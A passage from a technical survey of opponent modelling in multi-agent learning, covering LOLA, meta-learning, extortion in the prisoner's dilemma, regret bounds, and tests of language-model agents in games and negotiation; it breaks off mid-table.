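Switch detection relies on the opponent's behaviour staying steady between changes. An opponent that learns may change a little after every game, so a model fitted to its past behaviour is always slightly out of date. But learning usually changes behaviour in a predictable direction, and an agent can train to anticipate those changes.

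Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, treat successive versions of an opponent as a sequence of tasks. The agent starts with weights $\theta$, plays some games against version $i$ and uses them to update its weights to $\phi$. Training then judges the updated weights by how well they do against version $i+1$:

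$$\phi = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta), \qquad \text{choose } \theta \text{ and } \alpha \text{ to minimise } L_{i+1}(\phi)$$

$L_i$ is the agent's loss (its negative reward) against version $i$ of the opponent, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The method searches for starting weights from which a few updates produce a policy suited to the opponent's next version. This is called meta-learning because the agent learns how to learn. Ordinary training would instead make the agent good against a version of the opponent that no longer exists.

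Unlike most of the agents discussed so far, this one keeps changing its weights after training. It computes every update from the original $\theta$, because chained updates tended to become unstable. During play, it can't face the previous opponent again with its original weights, so it reuses the games it has already played and corrects for their coming from a different policy.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues tested the method with simulated wrestlers that met the same opponent for several rounds. Both sides could update their policies between rounds. When agents had only a few rounds to adapt, the meta-learned strategies clearly beat the other adaptation methods. *Meta learning for wrestling*, the researchers' account for OpenAI, also compares more than a hundred agents, some with fixed policies and others that adapted. When losing agents dropped out and winners were copied, the meta-learners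 were the fittest.

The method needs pairs of consecutive opponents to train on, and the changes between them must resemble those the agent will meet later. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* that this in effect requires all the opponents to use the same learning algorithm.

An agent can also model the opponent's learning explicitly. *Learning to Model Opponent Learning* (Davies, Tian and Wang, 2020) uses one recurrent network to summarise each episode and another to track how the opponent changes between episodes. The model predicts the opponent's next action from these changes and the current episode. In a game where a defender keeps an attacker away from a goal, it predicted actions more accurately than the same model without the part that tracks learning, and the defender's performance also improved. But the attacker always learned by MADDPG, so the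 test doesn't show whether the model could follow an opponent that learned in another way.

### LOLA: influencing what the opponent learns

These methods try to keep up with the opponent's learning. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) goes further with LOLA, in which an agent chooses its update partly for its effect on what the opponent learns next.

Let $V^1$ and $V^2$ be the two players' expected returns, which depend on both sets of weights, $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. Where ordinary policy gradient tries to increase $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$, LOLA aims to increase $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$, the return after the opponent has taken one learning step. It assumes that this step is ordinary gradient ascent, $\Delta\theta^2 = \eta \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$. For small steps, the update is approximately

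$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta \left(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\right)^{T} \nabla_{\theta^1} \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2,$$

where $\delta$ and $\eta$ are the two players' step sizes. The $\delta$ term is the ordinary update. The $\delta\eta$ term combines how the agent's weights affect the opponent's next step with how that step affects the agent's return.

Matching pennies shows what the extra term does. Two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 point from player 2 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. If player 1 shows heads with probability $(1+x)/2$ and player 2 with probability $(1+y)/2$, their expected returns are $V^1 = xy$ and $V^2 = -xy$. The ordinary gradient for player 1 is $y$, which leads to the same endless chase as in rock-paper-scissors. LOLA changes player 1's update to

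$$x \leftarrow x + \delta(y - \eta x).$$

The extra term pulls $x$ towards zero, which is an even mix of heads and tails. Player 1 could gain now by favouring heads, but player 2 would learn to exploit that preference. Foerster and colleagues ran a repeated version of the game in which players remember the last round. LOLA agents learned to play the even mix 98.8% of the time, and ordinary learners never did.

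"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) also tests the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. Defecting always scores higher in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two ordinary learners mostly defected and averaged −1.98 a round. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and usually learned tit-for-tat, which rewards cooperation and punishes defection. When a LOLA agent met an ordinary learner, it averaged −1.28 and the learner −1.54, so the learner did better than against another ordinary learner, but not as well as the LOLA agent.

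LOLA assumes that its opponent learns by a particular rule with a particular step size. It also needs the opponent's reward and, in the basic version, its exact weights. The agent can instead estimate the weights from the opponent's moves, but it then performs less well. Foerster and colleagues tested both versions in a coin game that differs from the shared-reward one described earlier. Players earn 1 point for any coin they take and lose 2 when the other player takes a coin of their colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's weights took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. With estimated weights, the figure fell to about 60%. Ordinary learners took any coin, so the figure for them was about half.

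### Simulating the opponent's reasoning

Yu and colleagues' method, model-based opponent modelling (MBOM), simulates what an improving opponent would do, without assuming a particular learning rule.

The agent first trains against a variety of opponents. From these games, it learns a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and rewards, and a basic opponent model, which predicts the opponent's actions. During play, it keeps updating the basic opponent model with the opponent's real moves. It then simulates possible sequences of opponent moves in the environment model and looks for the ones that would earn the opponent most, given how the agent would respond. It adjusts the opponent model to predict these moves, which gives a "level-1" model. Each repetition of this process gives a model of an opponent that reasons one level deeper.

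The agent doesn't know how deeply its real opponent reasons, so it combines the levels:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} \alpha_m\, \pi_m(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_m$ is the model at level $m$, and $\alpha_m$ rises when that model assigns high probability to the opponent's recent moves. This weighting reduces the risk of overestimating how many steps of reasoning the opponent uses.

Yu and colleagues tested MBOM in a football game in which the agent was a goalkeeper facing one shooter. Some shooters had fixed policies and some kept learning by PPO. Others also predicted the goalkeeper's actions and took these predictions into account.

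| Goalkeeper's method | Win rate, fixed shooter | Win rate, learning shooter | Win rate, reasoning shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without an opponent model | 40.6% | 21.5% | 25.8% |
| A later version of LOLA | 33.0% | 25.2% | 18.4% |
| Al-Shedivat and colleagues' meta-learning | 41.7% | 35.4% | 28.0% |
| Meta-learning with a LOLA-like term | 44.4% | 36.6% | 31.1% |
| MBOM | 59.5% | 51.3% | 64.2% |

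When Yu and colleagues removed the simulated levels and kept only the basic opponent model, the results barely changed against fixed opponents but got worse against the other opponents. This is good evidence that the simulated reasoning matters, because both versions had the same history of the opponent's moves. The gap between MBOM and LOLA is less informative, because LOLA is most useful when an agent can gain by leading its opponent towards cooperation, and a goalkeeper and a shooter can't gain by cooperating.

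MBOM requires the agent to see the opponent's actions and, in games that are neither zero-sum nor fully cooperative, to have the opponent's rewards from the training games. The computation needed for the simulation grows exponentially with the number of steps simulated, and errors in the environment model build up over those steps. MBOM also assumes that the opponent is moving towards a better reply. This assumption would mislead the agent if the opponent switched to another strategy at random.

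### Extortion

Al-Shedivat and colleagues' method prepares for the opponent's learning, and LOLA calculates the effect of that learning. Meulemans and colleagues instead let an agent discover how its opponents learn. Their agent's memory spans many episodes, and its opponents update their weights between episodes. Because the agent is trained to maximise its total reward over all the episodes, it can give up reward early on if doing so teaches its opponents behaviour that earns it more later.

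Learning this from experience is difficult because opponents usually update from a batch of $B$ parallel games. A single action in one game has only a small effect on the update, but the update then affects all $B$ games. Meulemans and colleagues' training method therefore credits each action in game $b$ with

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(R_b^{\text{now}} + \sum_{b'=1}^{B} R_{b'}^{\text{later}}\right),$$

where $R_b^{\text{now}}$ is the agent's remaining reward in the current episode of game $b$, and $R_{b'}^{\text{later}}$ is its reward in all later episodes of game $b'$. An earlier method gave too much weight to the current episode. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same networks with it, the agents ended up defecting.

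With their own method, agents that trained against ordinary learners learned to extort them. An extortion strategy makes cooperation the other player's best option but keeps most of the benefit. Meulemans and colleagues use the same prisoner's dilemma as Foerster and colleagues with 2 added to every payoff, so mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. In this version, a lone defector gets 2 and the player it betrays gets −1. The following strategy, for example, always gives its user three times the other player's long-run average:

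| What happened last round | Probability that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0.3 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the other player always defects, both it and the extorter end up with 0. If it always cooperates, it averages 0.43 and the extorter averages 1.29. A player that learns to maximise its own reward will therefore learn to cooperate, even though the extorter still defects in more than a quarter of the rounds.

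Two extorters playing each other would end up defecting forever. Each could do better by cooperating more, so extortion can turn into cooperation. When Meulemans and colleagues trained two extorters against each other, both became cooperative. Cooperation also emerged in groups that mixed extorters with ordinary learners, but not in groups without ordinary learners. Ordinary learners give extorters a reason to move away from defection, and other extorters give them a reason to be fairer.

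This also explains why LOLA leads to cooperation if it looks a few learning steps ahead, but not if it looks many steps ahead. After a few steps, the simulated opponent still resembles the other LOLA agent, so the agent learns to deal with an extorter. After many steps, the simulated opponent has become an ordinary learner that has yielded, so both agents learn to extort and neither learns to yield.

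Meulemans and colleagues found similar behaviour in a game where two players pick apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Either player can clean the river, or zap the other to freeze it for a while. Their agents got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning. When they played each other, the agents shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped less than agents trained by the earlier methods.

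### Adapting in memory and being exploited

Weis and colleagues showed in February 2026 that none of this requires opponents that update their weights during the interaction. They trained sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of an episode, on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against simple players. Each simple player was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of player they faced.

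The agents learned to cooperate with each other, and Weis and colleagues traced the cause in three stages. They first trained an agent against the simple players alone. It learned to work out its opponent's strategy within an episode and move towards the best response, using only its memory. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first by behaving in ways that made cooperation look like the best response. Finally, they trained two such extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative, first within episodes and then through changes to their weights.

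The agents didn't need explicit predictions to learn to cooperate. One of the two training methods built a model that predicted the next actions, observations and rewards, but the other, an ordinary actor-critic method that learned from reward, also led to cooperation. Without the simple players, or when the designers revealed who the opponent was, the agents defected.

The middle stage matters most for an agent that will meet external players. Its weights are usually fixed after training, so, like the frozen agent, it can adapt within an episode but cannot learn that an opponent is exploiting this adaptation. The agents cooperated in the final stage because both could keep changing their weights. A deployed agent may have no such protection against an opponent that learns, unless its training included opponents that tried to exploit it.

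### What can be proved

Experiments can cover only some of the ways an opponent might change. Theorists instead look for guarantees that hold against any opponent, usually by limiting the agent's regret, the gap between what it earned and what some benchmark would have earned. Over $K$ episodes, let $\mu^k$ be the agent's policy in episode $k$, $\nu^k$ the opponent's, and $V^{\mu,\nu}$ the agent's expected return. External regret compares the agent with the best single policy it could have used throughout:

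$$\text{Reg}_K = \max_{\mu} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(V^{\mu,\nu^k} - V^{\mu^k,\nu^k}\right)$$

Nash-value regret uses a less demanding benchmark, the value $V^*$ that the agent could guarantee itself by minimax play in a zero-sum game:

$$\text{NR}_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(V^* - V^{\mu^k,\nu^k}\right)$$

The same agent can look good or bad depending on the benchmark. In an earlier example, an opponent threw rock for 50 rounds and then scissors for 50. The plain tally scored 0 and the decaying tally scored 86. Their regrets are listed below, counting each round as an episode. A negative regret means the agent beat the benchmark.

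| Benchmark | Benchmark's total | Regret of plain tally | Regret of decaying tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the game (Nash-value regret) | 0 | 0 | −86 |
| Value if the opponent could use only rock and scissors | 33 | 33 | −53 |
| Best fixed throw, which is rock (external regret) | 50 | 50 | −36 |
| Best throw in every round (dynamic regret) | 100 | 100 | 14 |

An agent has a useful guarantee if its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, $K$, because its average regret per episode then shrinks towards zero. Ignoring constants, after 10,000 episodes, regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ is 100 and regret of order $K^{2/3}$ is about 464.

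No algorithm can guarantee low external regret against arbitrary opponents within a practical number of episodes in games with many states. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) proves this for agents that can't see the opponent's actions. Such an agent can't fully learn the rules of the game, because it can't separate their effects from the opponent's. In the worst case, its external regret is at least of order $\min(\sqrt{2^H K}, K)$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $K$ is the number of episodes. With 20 steps per episode, regret can grow in proportion to $K$ for about a million episodes.

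*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves that competing with the best fixed policy is intractable even if the agent sees the opponent's actions and the opponent only chooses among a limited number of policies that depend on the current state. Regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ becomes possible if the opponent reveals its policies and either its set of policies or the set the agent competes with is small, though the computation may still be impractical.

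*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* therefore uses the weaker Nash-value regret and gives an algorithm whose regret is at most of order $K^{2/3}$. But this guarantee is the same whether the opponent changes constantly or never changes. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with a benchmark that adjusts to the opponent. The benchmark is the value the game would have if the opponent could use only the policies it actually used. In the table, this is the benchmark that limits the opponent to rock and scissors. If the opponent never changes, the benchmark is the value of the best response to its one policy, and the measure becomes external regret. If the opponent uses a wide range of policies, the benchmark falls towards the ordinary value of the game.

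Their algorithm's regret by this measure, ignoring constants and logarithms, is at most

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{K} + (CK)^{1/3},\; \sqrt{LK}\right\}.$$

$C$ measures how much the opponent's policies differ in total from a fixed reference policy, and $L$ is one more than the number of times it switches. A steady opponent has $C = 0$, which gives $\sqrt{K}$. At worst, $C$ grows in proportion to $K$, which gives $K^{2/3}$. The $L$ term covers opponents that make large but rare changes. If an opponent switches once in a million episodes, $C$ may be very large, but $\sqrt{LK}$ is only about 1,400, compared with 10,000 for $K^{2/3}$.

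The algorithm doesn't need $C$ or $L$ as inputs. It keeps an upper estimate of its regret and restarts learning when the estimate exceeds the level expected against a steady opponent. This is similar to Mridul and colleagues' running error, but the algorithm monitors its rewards rather than its predictions. It has no opponent model, since it doesn't observe the opponent's actions. The guarantee applies to games with a manageable number of states and actions, and the opponent may change its policy only between episodes. Whether any algorithm can do better than $K^{2/3}$ in the worst case is an open question.

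An agent can have low regret and still do poorly if the opponent reacts to its moves. Suppose an agent always defects against tit-for-tat for 100 rounds, with the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues use. It earns 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. External regret takes the opponent's moves as given, and repeating any single action would not have earned more against those moves, so the agent's regret is zero. If it had always cooperated, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the agent would have earned 100.

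## Do language-model agents track their opponents?

Most of the agents described so far learned to deal with other players by training on the game they would play. A language model often encounters both the game and the opponent for the first time in its prompt. Its weights, trained on text and other tasks, stay fixed during play. Its memory of the opponent is a text record of past rounds or messages, which it rereads before each move. The sequence models that learned to infer their opponents in the prisoner's dilemma also relied on a history, but they had trained on that game for reward.

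A complete record of past play is an advantage, but the model's training may never have rewarded it for using such a record to infer how a particular opponent plays. An explicit opponent model is easy to obtain because a language model can write down a prediction about its opponent when asked. However, that prediction may be wrong or have no influence on the model's own move.

### Hide-and-seek with known beliefs

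Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested language models on a 50-round game in which a hider and a seeker each choose one of two places every round. The seeker gains 1 point if the places match and loses 1 if they differ, and the hider's score is the reverse.

The main opponents are programs that learn. An order-0 opponent estimates how often the model chooses each place. Order-1 and order-2 opponents treat the model as a learner too, and reason about what it expects them to do. Because the opponents are programs, the researchers can read both the opponent's belief (the probability it gives to the model choosing place 1) and the probability that the opponent will choose place 1 itself before every round.

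The design separately measures three things that a single score would combine. Live matches measure payoff. Recorded matches measure forecasts, because the model's answers can't change what it sees next. The researchers also gave the model hidden facts about the opponent to test whether it could use them to choose well.

In a game with two actions, a more accurate forecast can easily lead to a worse choice. Suppose the opponent will choose place 1 with probability 0.55. A seeker that forecasts 0.95 is off by 0.40 but still searches place 1, which is the better choice. A seeker that forecasts 0.45 is off by only 0.10 but searches place 2.

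Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the best replies from recorded matches raised its payoff against the order-2 opponent from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match as seeker, and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. Another version, trained to write a prediction before its move, also played better. But on six recorded matches, its forecasts were less accurate than always answering 50%, with a mean squared error of 0.131 compared with 0.052.

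Before fine-tuning, the model often chose replies that didn't fit its own predictions, mainly as seeker. When it wrote down a prediction of the opponent's next move and then its own best reply, the two fitted in 959 of 1,000 decisions as hider but only 394 as seeker. Larger models didn't reliably play better. Against the order-2 opponent, the version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights lost more points in both roles than the version with 3 billion.

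### Inferring the opponent or being told about it

Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on the opponent's action probabilities. The prompt gave the opponent's order, parameter settings and initial internal state, but not its current state or the rules for updating it. Training cut the forecast error from 0.081 to 0.010.

On a new set of matches, withholding the specification raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052, or from a typical error of about 11 percentage points to about 23. The model had learned to forecast a known kind of opponent, but not to tell which kind it was playing against.

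Further training helped when it required that inference. One copy received more examples that always included the specification, and another received the same examples with the specification missing from half of them. When tested without the specification, the second copy had an error of 0.034, compared with 0.049 for the first. The second copy improved against order-1 and order-2 opponents but got worse against order-0 ones. Against order-2 opponents, it still didn't clearly beat a constant guess of 50%. Recurrent agents similarly learned to tell partners apart when their training rewarded it.

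Given the exact rules, GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, tracked the opponent's internal state from round to round and calculated the action probability to within 0.001 on 52 of 54 decisions.

It did much worse without the rules or the opponent's identity. Over 24 matches, its forecast error was 0.064. When the prompt also asked it to report the opponent's belief, the error was 0.059, a difference small enough to be chance. The reported beliefs were less accurate than always answering 50%, with an error of 0.027 compared with 0.013. A predictor trained on this task had a forecast error of 0.019 from the same histories, so they did contain more information than GPT-5.4 extracted. (The predictor had practised on such opponents, and GPT-5.4 had not.)

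In a separate test on 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 received either its own earlier estimate of the opponent's belief or the true belief. It chose the best action 66.7% of the time with its own estimate and 96.3% of the time with the true belief. Beliefs copied from other matches led to worse choices than true ones, so the improvement depended on what the belief was, not just on being given a number.

Using a true belief about what the opponent expects takes little reasoning in this game, however, because in both roles the model only has to do what the opponent doesn't expect. If a hider expects the seeker on the left, it will probably go right, so the seeker should go right. If a seeker expects the hider on the left, it will probably go left, so the hider should also go right. GPT-5.4 had little success with the harder part, which is finding out what the opponent expects.

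The 54 decisions came from only six recorded matches of one simple game. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and GPT-OSS families. They didn't test any Claude or Gemini model, or OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, so the strongest current systems may not have this weakness.

### Programs that imitate people and models

Language models do better against opponents whose patterns they can detect by counting. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) compared 411 people with four language models at rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 programs. Some programs chose 90% of their throws by a simple rule based on the last few moves. Others predicted the player's next throw from patterns in earlier ones and played to beat it.

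Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the rule-following programs, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually reached a similar win rate. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, got worse as the game went on. The people and models all did roughly as well as chance against the most complex of the rule-following programs.

The researchers used AlphaEvolve to describe how the players behaved. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Programs scored higher for predicting a player's next throw in games they hadn't been fitted to, and for being simple. For each kind of player, the researchers then examined the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

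All of these programs combined learning from reward with a record of the opponent's throws. They differed in how detailed that record was:

| Player | Record of the opponent in the fitted program |
|---|---|
| People, GPT-OSS-120B | 3 entries, one for each throw |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 3 × 3 table, throws counted separately after each previous move |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 × 3 × 3 table |

If an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors, for example, a count of its past throws won't help an agent predict the next one, because all three are equally common. An agent that records which throw follows each one can predict every move after the first few rounds.

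None of the programs reasoned about what the opponent expected the player to do. This fits the results of both experiments. Players won less often against opponent programs that were studying them, and GPT-5.4 had trouble inferring beliefs in hide-and-seek, where the opponent's next move depends on what it has learned about the model.

Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses, because a program that predicts a player's throws may still work differently from the player. The preference for simple programs could also hide occasional deeper reasoning, and the program for people averages over players of very different skill. The exact table sizes are uncertain because the programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 each predicted the other two models' moves nearly as well as their own model's.

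### Simulating the other negotiator

A language model doesn't necessarily learn from past interactions, even when they are in its prompt. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate the price of an item 20 times in a row, with all past negotiations in the prompt. They tried 49 pairings of negotiating styles, such as "cunning" and "fully rational". In most pairings, the first player earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

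Their remedy adapts fictitious play to negotiation. Counting the opponent's past actions doesn't work there because the same message rarely comes up twice, so a second language model reads the past negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and then plays the opponent in simulations. Before each message, the agent brainstorms five strategies, drafts a message for each and simulates the rest of the negotiation from each draft. It then sends the draft with the highest simulated reward.

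The loss from an imperfect opponent model has a limit. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let $\epsilon_h$ be the largest possible error in the probabilities that the model gives to the opponent's actions at turn $h$. An agent that plays the best reply to the model then falls short of the best reply to the real opponent by at most

$$2\sum_h \epsilon_h.$$

The published bound omits the factor of 2, but errors about two options can add up. Suppose two offers are each worth 1 if accepted, and the opponent would accept the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. A model that estimates both at about 50% is off by only about 0.1 on each, but the agent may then make the second offer and lose 0.2 on average.

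The researchers tested the method with Claude, Qwen and Llama models in two games, the price negotiation and a trade of resources, with each model playing both sides. The method raised reward in all 12 cases, and in 11 of them by more than any alternative they tried on these models. The simulation's share of the gain varied. When Qwen was the seller, simulation added 18.5 to its reward, but just having a model rate the five drafts added 18.1. When Qwen was the buyer, simulation added 10.0 and rating alone added 4.1.

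Asking the model to carry out the whole procedure in a single response was less reliable than running separate simulations. In one version of the trading game, the single-response method lowered Llama's reward by 16.3, while separate simulations raised it by 13.3.

With a longer history, the opponent model's top-ranked draft was also more often the one that would have done best against the real opponent. But the model imitates the opponent's average past behaviour, so it could predict poorly after the opponent changes abruptly, as a plain tally does.

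### A graph of the opponent's reasoning

In *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the language model builds a diagram of how the opponent decides. The diagram is a structural causal model, in which arrows point to each variable from the variables it depends on. At first, arrows run directly from what the agent can observe to the opponent's action.

After each round, the language model generates a possible explanation for the opponent's action. The system turns this explanation into intermediate variables, such as a belief about what the other players will do. It merges variables that mean the same thing and keeps the most frequent ones. To predict the next action, the language model works through a diagram of these variables one at a time. For each variable, the system gives it examples of earlier reasoning that led to a correct prediction about this opponent.

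The main test was a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 100, and whoever comes closest to 80% of the average wins. Averaged over seven kinds of opponent, the method won 53% of the time, compared with 45% for the next best method, which reasons explicitly about what the others think. In an auction game where players bid for water to stay alive, it survived 7.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.1.

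Adding the parts one at a time shows what each contributed in the number game:

| Version | Prediction deviation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| With direct arrows only | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| With intermediate variables | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| With rare variables removed | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| With examples of past reasoning | 25.3% | 0.61 |

Direct arrows brought most of the improvement in prediction, but intermediate variables raised the win rate most, even though they improved prediction by only about 3 points. As in hide-and-seek, prediction error is therefore a poor guide to how much a change will help an agent win.

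The finished diagram and examples also helped weaker models. LLaMA-3-8B's win rate rose from 0.07 to 0.31 when it used a diagram that GPT-4o had built for the same opponent.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows in their diagram are not verified causes. The system also saves a chain of reasoning whenever the final prediction is right, even if the belief it attributed to the opponent along the way is wrong. Hide-and-seek would be a good test of these inferred beliefs, because the opponent's true beliefs are available for comparison. The experiments used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The diagram stayed fixed during the main tests, so they provide little evidence about how the system handles opponents that change.

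*Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents that revise their strategies at the same time as the agent. The agent keeps its strategy as written advice and adopts a revision only if it earns more than the current advice against saved versions of past opponents. In auctions and a market game, agents with this check made fewer revisions and ended closer to equilibrium than agents without it. These results are evidence of steadier learning rather than better tracking, since an agent can play an equilibrium strategy without knowing anything about a particular opponent.

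### Coding agents with unfamiliar partners

A language model can also write a program before the game that then plays without it. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (language models that can write and run code) two hours to write such a program, called a policy, for a cooperative game. The agents could test their policies only in self-play, but the policies were meant to do well with partners that other agents had written independently.

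In the standard nine-card version of Yokai, GPT-6 Astra's policies scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play. Other-Play, the best earlier method in cross-play, scored 6.6 in self-play and 4.8 in cross-play. The coding agents also scored highest in cross-play on all six layouts of OvercookedV2. Policies written by different language models worked well together.

Part of the explanation is that the agents were instructed to avoid private conventions, and did. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, the stronger models produced policies with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. In layouts with a button that displays the recipe, one of GPT-6 Astra's policies pressed it when the cook needed the information. The button means the same thing to everyone, so the players didn't need to agree on a code.

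Other policies did model their partners. In two of the layouts, one player sees the recipe and has to signal it to the cook without an agreed code. One of Claude Fable 5.1's cooks assigns probabilities to 17 explanations of the partner's signals, including that they mean nothing, and updates those probabilities after deliveries. A signalling policy by GPT-6 Astra estimates how the cook interprets each signal, then sends the one most likely to produce the right dish. Each time it learns from the cook's choice, it mixes in 15% of its starting beliefs, which helps it adjust if the cook changes its interpretation.

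These are explicit opponent models, much like the beliefs about types described earlier, except that a language model wrote the list of types. In these two layouts, Claude Fable 5.1's policies averaged 172 and 218 in cross-play, while no earlier method exceeded 23. The researchers didn't measure how much the belief updates contributed to these scores. Separately written policies may also do well because they start from the same natural guess, such as a signal on the left for the first recipe, and have little left to infer. Repeating the games with the updates switched off would distinguish between these explanations.

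In Hanabi, the results depend more on shared conventions than on modelling a partner. Chirra and colleagues tested policies by pairing them with bots trained on records of human games and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows a published set of human conventions. The table includes off-belief learning, an earlier method that restricts how agents interpret each other's past moves.

| Two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play | With human-trained bots | With Will-Hanabi bot |
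|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, high entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's code | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Agents trained with the high entropy bonus, which almost closed the gap between separate training runs, scored poorly with both kinds of bot. Avoiding private codes made those agents compatible with one another, but not with players who have their own conventions. Reading the conventions raised Claude Fable 5.1's score with the Will-Hanabi bot by more than 5 points but slightly lowered its score with the human-trained bots, so the agent had learned a particular code rather than a general way of adapting to partners.

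The last row combines code with self-play. A recurrent network was trained in self-play while also learning to imitate the moves of a GPT-6 Astra policy that followed the conventions. The network scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than that bot does with a copy of itself, where the average is 21.05.

Knowledge from pretraining probably helped as well. Claude Fable 5.1 earned 86% of the marks on questions about the Hanabi conventions without seeing the documentation, which may be why it did fairly well with the Will-Hanabi bot even before it received the conventions. Memorised solutions are a less likely explanation in OvercookedV2, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts, and its policies also scored well in cross-play on two layouts the researchers had newly designed.

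## How can one tell whether an agent uses what it knows about others?

A program that keeps explicit beliefs about its partner, like Claude Fable 5.1's cook in OvercookedV2, may get its score from something other than those beliefs. The same may be true of a neural network, which is harder to check because its beliefs are not written out explicitly.

Suppose an agent and its partner both see a red or green light, then each choose left or right, and both score if they match. The partner goes left on red and right on green. An agent that follows the same rule will score every round, and its moves will correlate perfectly with its partner's, even though it ignores its partner. A probe could even decode the partner's next move from the agent's internal state, because the light determines that move. But with a new partner that follows the opposite rule, the agent would fail every round. To find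 out whether an agent uses information about its partner, a researcher has to change that information, keep the light the same, and see whether the agent's move changes.

### Signalling and listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, studied this problem in agents that can send each other messages. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if another agent's message changes its behaviour. Formally, an agent with policy $\pi$ and observation $o$ listens if there is some message $m$ for which

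$$\lVert \pi(o, \mathbf{0}) - \pi(o, m) \rVert_\tau > 0,$$

where $\mathbf{0}$ is a blank message made of zeros, and the left-hand side is the distance between the courses of play expected with and without the message. Nearly every agent with a message input meets this definition to some extent, so the useful question is how much it listens.

Most measures in use at the time captured only signalling. One of them, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

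$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

The probabilities come from counting how often each message and action occur together over many games. The score is 0 if messages and actions are unrelated. With two equally common actions, a message that always reveals the action scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and one that matches it 80% of the time scores about 0.19.

The recipient doesn't appear in this formula. Using the recipient's action instead can fail to show that the recipient relies on the messages. Suppose the sender always announces its move truthfully and the recipient always picks the best reply. If the payoffs change at random from game to game, the best reply to "left" is left in half the games and right in the other half. Averaged over all games, messages and replies look unrelated, even though the recipient relied on every message.

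Lowe and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called the causal influence of communication. They hold one game's payoffs fixed, give the recipient each possible message in turn, and calculate the mutual information between the message and the recipient's action. They then average the result over games.

### Messages that nobody needed

In their experiments, two agents with partly overlapping interests played games defined by the payoffs for each combination of actions. Both agents could see both players' payoffs, and each sent one message before they acted simultaneously. When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents never learned to communicate. The table shows the results when every round had new random payoffs.

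| | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible messages | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Speaker consistency, normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Speaker consistency, scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
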